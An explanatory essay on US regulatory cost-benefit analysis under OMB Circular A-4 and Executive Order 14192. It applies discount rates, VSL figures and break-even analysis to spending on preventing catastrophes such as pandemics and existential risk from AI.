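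While the revision was still a draft, Bressler commented on Shulman and Thornley's paper. He thought their 7% discount rate was far too high and their scope too narrow, since the main calculation left out foreigners, most effects on future generations, and risk aversion. He pointed out that the government already counted climate damage up to 500 years ahead. Most of these criticisms strengthen Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, because the two had deliberately chosen cautious inputs.

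Bressler's last and more damaging criticism is that, with so many benefits left out, the result depends heavily on probabilities from the effective altruism community and prediction markets. He expected that public commenters, OIRA and eventually the courts might reject such figures as too speculative, at least for risks that humans create.

He recommended break-even analysis, which finds how large an uncertain benefit must be for a policy to be worth its cost. The 2003 circular already described the method, but in 2023 OMB added catastrophes as an example. An agency may know roughly how much damage a catastrophe would do, but not how much a rule would reduce its probability. It can then calculate the reduction at which the rule's benefits would equal its costs, and let decision-makers judge whether the rule would achieve it.

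For Shulman and Thornley's programme, the formula is:

break-even cut in risk = 0.1 points × cost ÷ value of a 0.1-point cut

The table applies it at three discount rates. All the figures except the $646 billion come from repeating the original calculation, with a $7 million VSL and benefits after ten years, and are not Shulman and Thornley's or OMB's own. Net benefit is the value of a 0.1-point cut minus the $400 billion cost.

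| Discount rate | Value of a 0.1-point cut | Net benefit of the $400 billion package | Break-even cut for the package | Break-even cut for a $10 billion AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $646 billion | $246 billion | 0.062 points | 1 in 65,000 |
| 3% | $945 billion | $545 billion | 0.042 points | 1 in 95,000 |
| 2% | $1.04 trillion | $642 billion | 0.038 points | 1 in 104,000 |

Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% lowers the package's break-even risk reduction by more than a third. If the whole $400 billion displaced private investment and the shadow price of capital were 1.2, the break-even reduction at 2% would be 0.046 points, still well below the figure at 7%. Moving from 3% to 2% makes much less difference because the benefits arrive within ten years.

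The AI programme would need only a very small effect to pass a cost-benefit test. Ord's estimate implies a risk from AI of about 1% a decade, so the programme would have to remove about one part in 700 of that risk at a 7% discount rate, or one part in 1,100 at 2%. If Ord's figure were a hundred times too high, it would have to remove about a seventh or an eleventh of the risk. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would therefore fail the test only if the risk were tiny or the work achieved almost nothing.

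Ord's objection that weaker parts of the package may fail on their own still applies to the pandemic measures at the lower rate. If the programme cuts all three risks by the same proportion, for a total of 0.1 percentage points, the pandemic measures are worth about $170 billion at 2%, but they cost $300 billion. Even with a $12 million VSL, the top of OMB's reported range, they are worth only about $290 billion. To pass, they would have to reduce the risk by more or be justified by the separate case based on ordinary pandemics.

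Break-even analysis makes the argument easier to defend because an agency no longer has to claim to know the probability. But it still has to persuade a sceptical reader that the programme would achieve the required cut. OMB warned agencies not to present a rule's uncertain net benefits as certain.

OMB also cautioned that the ratio of benefits to costs is not a meaningful measure of net benefits. A $10 billion programme with benefits of $100 billion has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of $90 billion, while the full package at 7% has a ratio of only 1.6 but a net benefit of $246 billion. An agency therefore cannot determine how much to spend from Shulman and Thornley's ratio of more than 20 on their preferred inputs. It would have to compare programmes of different sizes and choose the one with the largest net benefit.

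### What the peer reviewers objected to

Blomquist (2025), in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, compared the comments of all nine reviewers, including his own. On his reading, they nearly agreed on a central discount rate of about 3%, with results also reported at other rates, and thought 1.7% implied too much precision. Christina Romer argued that recent averages might be too low because expansionary monetary policy had held down Treasury yields for much of the previous 15 years. Kenneth Gillingham opposed returning to the old rates and recommended 2% with a shadow price of capital.

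W. Kip Viscusi, in *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, also suggested 2%, but wanted agencies to report results at 3% as well so that people could compare new analyses with old ones. He warned that courts might overturn a rule if its discount rate lacked a strong economic justification, and that citing OMB's guidance would not be enough. OMB moved to 2%, citing the change of inflation index, and kept a single default rate.

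The reviewers objected more strongly to distributional weights, which count a dollar for more when it goes to a poorer person. OMB let agencies use them in their main estimate, with this formula:

weight = (group's median income ÷ US median income)^(−1.4)

With income weights, a dollar gained or lost by a group on half the median income counts as $2.64, and a dollar for a group on twice the median counts as $0.38. OMB told agencies not to weight the VSL, because they already use the same value for rich and poor. Weights could still lower the costs in the catastrophe calculation. If people on twice the median income paid the whole $400 billion, it would count as about $150 billion. But OMB acknowledged that it is often impossible to tell who ultimately pays for government spending.

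By Blomquist's count, all but one of the reviewers wanted the weights left out of the main estimate. The exception, Romer, did not address the question directly. Viscusi called the weights arbitrary and noted that a uniform VSL already favours the poor. For workers at the tenth percentile of income, the uniform VSL is 1.9 times the value implied by their own willingness to pay. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, OMB replied that its figure of 1.4 came from the most comprehensive and up-to-date survey of the research. OMB kept the weights, but added that agencies should not use a weighted estimate as their main one if it is less informative than the conventional estimate, which they had to publish regardless.

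On effects abroad, Viscusi wanted agencies always to report domestic benefits and to treat them as the main result, since many statutes aim to benefit the "Nation". William Pizer accepted a global analysis in some cases, if agencies valued foreign benefits at what the recipients would be willing to pay. Gillingham thought a purely domestic figure could mislead because it ignores how other countries respond to American policy.

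In the final circular, OMB kept the option of using a global estimate as the main one. It gave the example of greenhouse gases, arguing that the available models captured only part of the damage to Americans and that counting global harm might lead other countries to cut their own emissions. The first reason matters little for Shulman and Thornley's calculation, which separates American deaths from foreign ones by population share. The second applies to pandemics and AI at least as well as to climate change.

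Viscusi had advised OMB to have agencies report results at several discount rates and show domestic and global benefits side by side, so that administrations with different views could use the same analyses. He thought this would make the circular last longer. In his view, the only important change OMB made to the draft was raising the discount rate from 1.7% to 2%.

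## The 2025 revocation and the estimates made since

President Trump signed Executive Order 14192 on January 31, 2025, less than two weeks after taking office. The order, which the Federal Register (2025) published on February 6, directed OMB in section 6(b) to revoke the 2023 edition of A-4, along with its appendices and accompanying documents, and to reinstate the edition of September 17, 2003. OMB did so on February 12 in memorandum M-25-15. The order didn't mention A-94, but on April 8 Vought, the director of OMB, also revoked the 2023 edition of that circular. His memorandum, M-25-23, immediately restored the 1992 text.

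The 2023 edition of A-4 had applied to most final rules for only six weeks, compared with twenty years for the edition it replaced, OMB (2003). Agencies therefore left almost no record of how they would have used the lower discount rate or the footnote on catastrophes. OMB's list of memoranda shows no further change to A-4 up to June 24, 2026, and as of December 6, 2026, there was still no news of another revision.

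### The rates and values in force

The discount rate now depends on the question an agency is trying to answer.

| Question | Guidance | Discount rate after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Do a regulation's benefits justify its costs? | A-4 (2003) | 3% and 7%, with an optional lower rate for effects on later generations |
| Is a public investment worth making? | A-94 (1992) | 7% |
| What is the cheapest way to get a fixed result? | A-94, Appendix C | 1.1% over 3 years, 1.6% over 10, 2.0% over 20 or 30 |
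| How much does a regulation add to an agency's capped costs? | Guidance on Executive Order 14192 | 7% |

The low rates in the third row are forecasts of what the Treasury will pay to borrow, taken from Vought (2026), *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*. OMB derived its 2% rate in 2023 from the same kind of interest rate. Vought's memorandum bars agencies from using the forecast rates for regulations or for deciding whether a public investment is worthwhile. An agency would therefore use 7% to decide whether to build a network for detecting new pathogens, and 2% or less to choose between two designs that would work equally well.

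Agencies still choose their own value of a statistical life (VSL). The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* dates from 1993, and the department has adjusted its figure for prices and incomes since a full update in 2013. Its central value for 2024 was $13.7 million, up from the $11.8 million for 2021 that Shulman and Thornley cite. Putting the newer figure into their formula, with a 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk and a 7% discount rate, gives a benefit of about $1.26 trillion. Higher prices have also raised the programme's cost, so the ratio of benefits to costs would rise proportionally less than the VSL.

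Two agencies have recently changed how they value lives. The Consumer Product Safety Commission published new guidance on the value of a statistical life (VSL) in April 2024, but withdrew it on February 24, 2026 and returned to its earlier method, which it described as consistent with other agencies' methods. Its reasons included a greater risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the regulations it wanted (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2026).

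The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) went further in a rule on gas turbines published on January 15, 2026. It stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, most of which come from preventing early deaths. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026) quotes the agency's explanation that its past methods had given the public "a false sense of precision". EPA will still quantify emission reductions while it considers other techniques, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026).

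The research institute Resources for the Future disputes EPA's reasoning in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, defending the old methods as peer-reviewed approaches that the agency had used for decades. Uncertainty seems a better reason to publish a range of values than to publish none. Officials must still consider benefits that are not given a dollar value, but the total then includes the costs without those benefits.

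EPA's decision applies to two pollutants and doesn't bind other agencies, but it is a bad sign for the catastrophe argument. Researchers have studied deaths from fine particles in large populations for decades, while nobody has observed a catastrophe that killed 5 billion people. An agency that finds estimates of fine-particle deaths too uncertain to put a dollar value on is unlikely to accept estimates of deaths from such a catastrophe.

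### The ten-for-one rule and the cap on costs

Executive Order 14192 added a second test for new regulations. For each one, an agency must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal and use the savings to offset the new costs. In fiscal year 2025, the total cost of an agency's new and repealed regulations had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal 2026, the director of OMB sets a yearly limit, which can be negative, on the costs each agency may add.

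Agencies count only costs towards these limits. Suppose that a rule requiring laboratories to install better containment equipment would cost $100 million and prevent deaths valued at $500 million. The rule easily passes a net-benefit test, but the agency must still find ten deregulatory actions that together save at least $100 million. It would need the same savings if the deaths prevented were valued at $101 million. Clark (2025), then acting head of OIRA, explained in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192* that even money a safety rule saves on medical care usually counts as a benefit, so it doesn't reduce the savings the agency must find.

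The older test applies alongside the new one. Clark told agencies that Clinton's order still governs regulatory review, and that they must weigh benefits as well as costs when they issue rules and when they repeal them. An agency therefore shouldn't repeal a valuable rule just to make room for another. But that protection is weaker if the agency no longer puts a dollar value on the benefits of the rule it wants to repeal.

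The order exempts regulations that concern military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration functions, as well as agencies' own organisation and staff. The OMB director can exempt others. A rule on dangerous pathogens or advanced AI might qualify as national security, but Clark's guidance makes this hard. The agency's analysis must show that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. The agency and OIRA must also agree that there is good cause to skip the usual public comment period. For guidance and similar documents, they must instead agree that applying the order would be impracticable or against the public interest.

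An agency facing an emergency such as a health crisis can act first, but it usually still has to find its ten repeals later. Clark listed federal public health orders among the actions that can need offsets. A rule that aligns American standards with foreign ones may also need them if it raises costs, which makes it harder for the United States to join the kind of international agreement that Thornley suggested for sharing the cost of prevention.

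So far, the ten-for-one ratio has been easy to meet. OMB's *Regulatory Reform under Executive Order 14192* reports 646 deregulatory actions and five regulatory ones in fiscal 2025, with savings of $211.8 billion. The ratio of 129 to 1 makes the effort look larger than it was, because any final action that cuts costs, however small, counts as deregulatory, while a new regulation counts only if it is significant and imposes costs. Only 218 of the 646 actions changed the Code of Federal Regulations. The $211.8 billion includes only cost savings, without subtracting lost benefits.

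Agencies can save surplus repeals for later years. The Department of Health and Human Services, which would probably write many rules on pandemics, took 40 deregulatory actions and two regulatory ones. That left it with enough repeals for two more significant rules, if it also stayed within its cost allowance. The order doesn't limit what Congress spends, so most of Shulman and Thornley's programme would need no repeals.

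### What AI risk alone would justify spending

Shulman and Thornley set aside $10 billion for AI over a decade but didn't try to find the best amount. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, took up that problem in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with COVID-19, estimating that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a risk of death of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, so a similar effort might be worthwhile.

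A simple VSL calculation points to even more spending. At $10 million per statistical life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that amount would justify spending more than 5% of GDP annually. This assumes the money would remove the whole risk, so Jones builds a model that drops the assumption.

In the model, society divides its income *y* between consumption and spending *x* on reducing the risk. It chooses *x* to maximise:

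u(y − x) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here *u* is the wellbeing that people get from consumption now, δ(x) is the probability of catastrophe after spending *x*, and βV is the present value of the life they will have if they survive. Spending should rise until the last dollar's loss of consumption hurts as much as its reduction in risk helps. That condition can be written as:

spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of future life relative to consumption

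Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The result depends on how large the risk is, how much of it spending can remove, how quickly returns diminish, and how soon the danger arrives. The best amount to spend is zero if the first dollars reduce the risk too little, but Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in many of the cases he considers, even if people place no value on future generations.

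One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, or 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside for AI. The two figures are compatible, because a programme can be worth its cost and still be far too small.

In a rough version of the calculation, the right amount to spend depends heavily on how much spending reduces the risk. If people each consume $85,000 a year and the VSL is $10 million, future life is worth about 12 times a decade's consumption. With a remaining risk of 1% over the decade, spending 1% of GDP is the right amount if doubling the spending would cut the risk by about 6%. With a remaining risk of 0.1%, doubling it would have to cut the risk by about 45%. Nobody has measured this effect for AI safety research, so Jones's estimate has the same weakness as Shulman and Thornley's, which relies on a 0.1-point reduction in risk.

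Jones's result doesn't use any OMB discount rate, so the revocation of the 2023 circular doesn't affect it. People in his model do discount the future, but he uses the VSL to determine how much they value the rest of their lives, and that value already reflects their impatience.

### Why a VSL cannot simply be scaled up

Multiplying a VSL by a large risk overstates what someone would pay to remove that risk, because each additional thousand dollars would mean giving up something more important.

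If a 1% loss of income hurts equally at every level of income, and the person has to pay out of a single year's income *y*, the most they would pay is:

y × (1 − e^(−VSL × risk ÷ y))

The table applies this formula to someone with $85,000 a year and a VSL of $10 million.

| Risk of death removed | VSL × risk | Most the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $994 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $9,400 |
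| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | $59,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | just under $85,000 |

Simple multiplication works well up to a risk of about 1 in 1,000 but is unreliable above that. In Jones's model, each dollar of consumption becomes more valuable as society spends more on safety, so the recommended spending can be very high but never exceeds what people have.

Shulman and Thornley's main result still holds after this correction. Their programme lowers each American's risk by 0.055 percentage points, and at a VSL of $7 million the formula reduces the value of that lower risk by only about 2%. It reduces their preferred estimate, which is based on a 0.5-percentage-point cut in the risk of catastrophe and $11.8 million per life, by about 17%. Spreading the payments over several years would make both reductions smaller.

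The response to COVID-19 suggests that the gap may be wider in practice. Under this formula, removing a 0.3% risk should be worth about 30% of a year's income, but Jones estimates the actual sacrifice at 4% of GDP. The comparison is loose because the response removed only part of the risk and much of the lost output came from people choosing to stay at home. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that voters would accept the highest VSL-based figures.

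A catastrophe also differs from the workplace risks used to estimate the VSL because it would kill everyone's family and friends at the same time. People might pay more to prevent that than to lower their own risk alone, and wage studies can't measure how much more.

### Estimates of the risk and what governments spend

The 1% risk in these examples is within the range of published estimates, which is wide. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, put the chance at 10% or more.

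The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. Its AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. The two groups remained far apart even though they had months to debate. Both exercises predate the current generation of AI models, so neither is a good guide to what the same people would say now.

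Even the lowest of these figures, a 0.38% risk by 2100, would support a small programme. That risk is about 0.05 percentage points a decade, and Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme would have to remove about one-thirtieth of that to break even at a 7% discount rate. Spending 1% of GDP would be much harder to justify at this level of risk.

Governments have spent far less than either amount. Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. That $10 million is a hundredth of the yearly sum in Shulman and Thornley's programme and about 1/30,000 of 1% of GDP. Total federal spending on AI safety was higher, because this figure leaves out research grants from bodies such as the National Science Foundation. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce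 that became its AI Security Institute.

### The lives lost by waiting

All of these estimates include the dangers of AI but not the lives it might save. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers both in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, and a superintelligence might cure most diseases and stop ageing. If it could, people would die during each year of delay whom it could have saved.

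Bostrom's simplest calculation compares life expectancies. It assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would live about 1,400 years if superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it would then raise life expectancy even with a 97% chance that it killed everyone at once, because 3% of 1,400 is 42. He also considers progress in safety, discounting, and the possibility that extra centuries of life are worth less than the first decades. High risks are often still worth accepting in these versions, but in many of them it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

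The argument can be put in the same terms as Shulman and Thornley's. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7% of the world's population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points to save as many lives as would be lost to the delay. On Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI this century, the pause would have to remove about a fourteenth of that risk. That seems possible for the first year if researchers used it well, but a fifth or tenth year would be harder to justify.

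These figures depend heavily on what superintelligence could do for health, and how soon. If it prevented only a tenth of deaths in its first years, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk by just 0.07 points. The claim that it would end ageing is at least as speculative as the claim that $400 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points, so a regulator who rejected one for lack of evidence would have to reject the other.

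Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who already exist. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that if all possible future people count, even a small reduction in existential risk is worth a very long delay. Shulman and Thornley can't fully rely on that argument, because they chose to make a case that works without much concern for future generations.

The argument applies much more to slowing AI than to paying for safety research. Research can lower the risk without postponing any benefits, and if it achieves a given level of safety sooner, it shortens the pause that a cautious government would want. If a one-year pause at the current pace of research would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, it would lead to more deaths than it prevented, based on the figures above. If research went twice as fast, the same pause would cut the risk by a full point.

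Executive Order 14192 widens this difference because it can require an agency to repeal existing rules when it issues a new regulation, but not when it gives a grant for safety research. If a regulation slowed AI companies down, the agency would count their losses as a cost and, unless the regulation qualified for an exemption, would have to make ten repeals with savings large enough to cover them.
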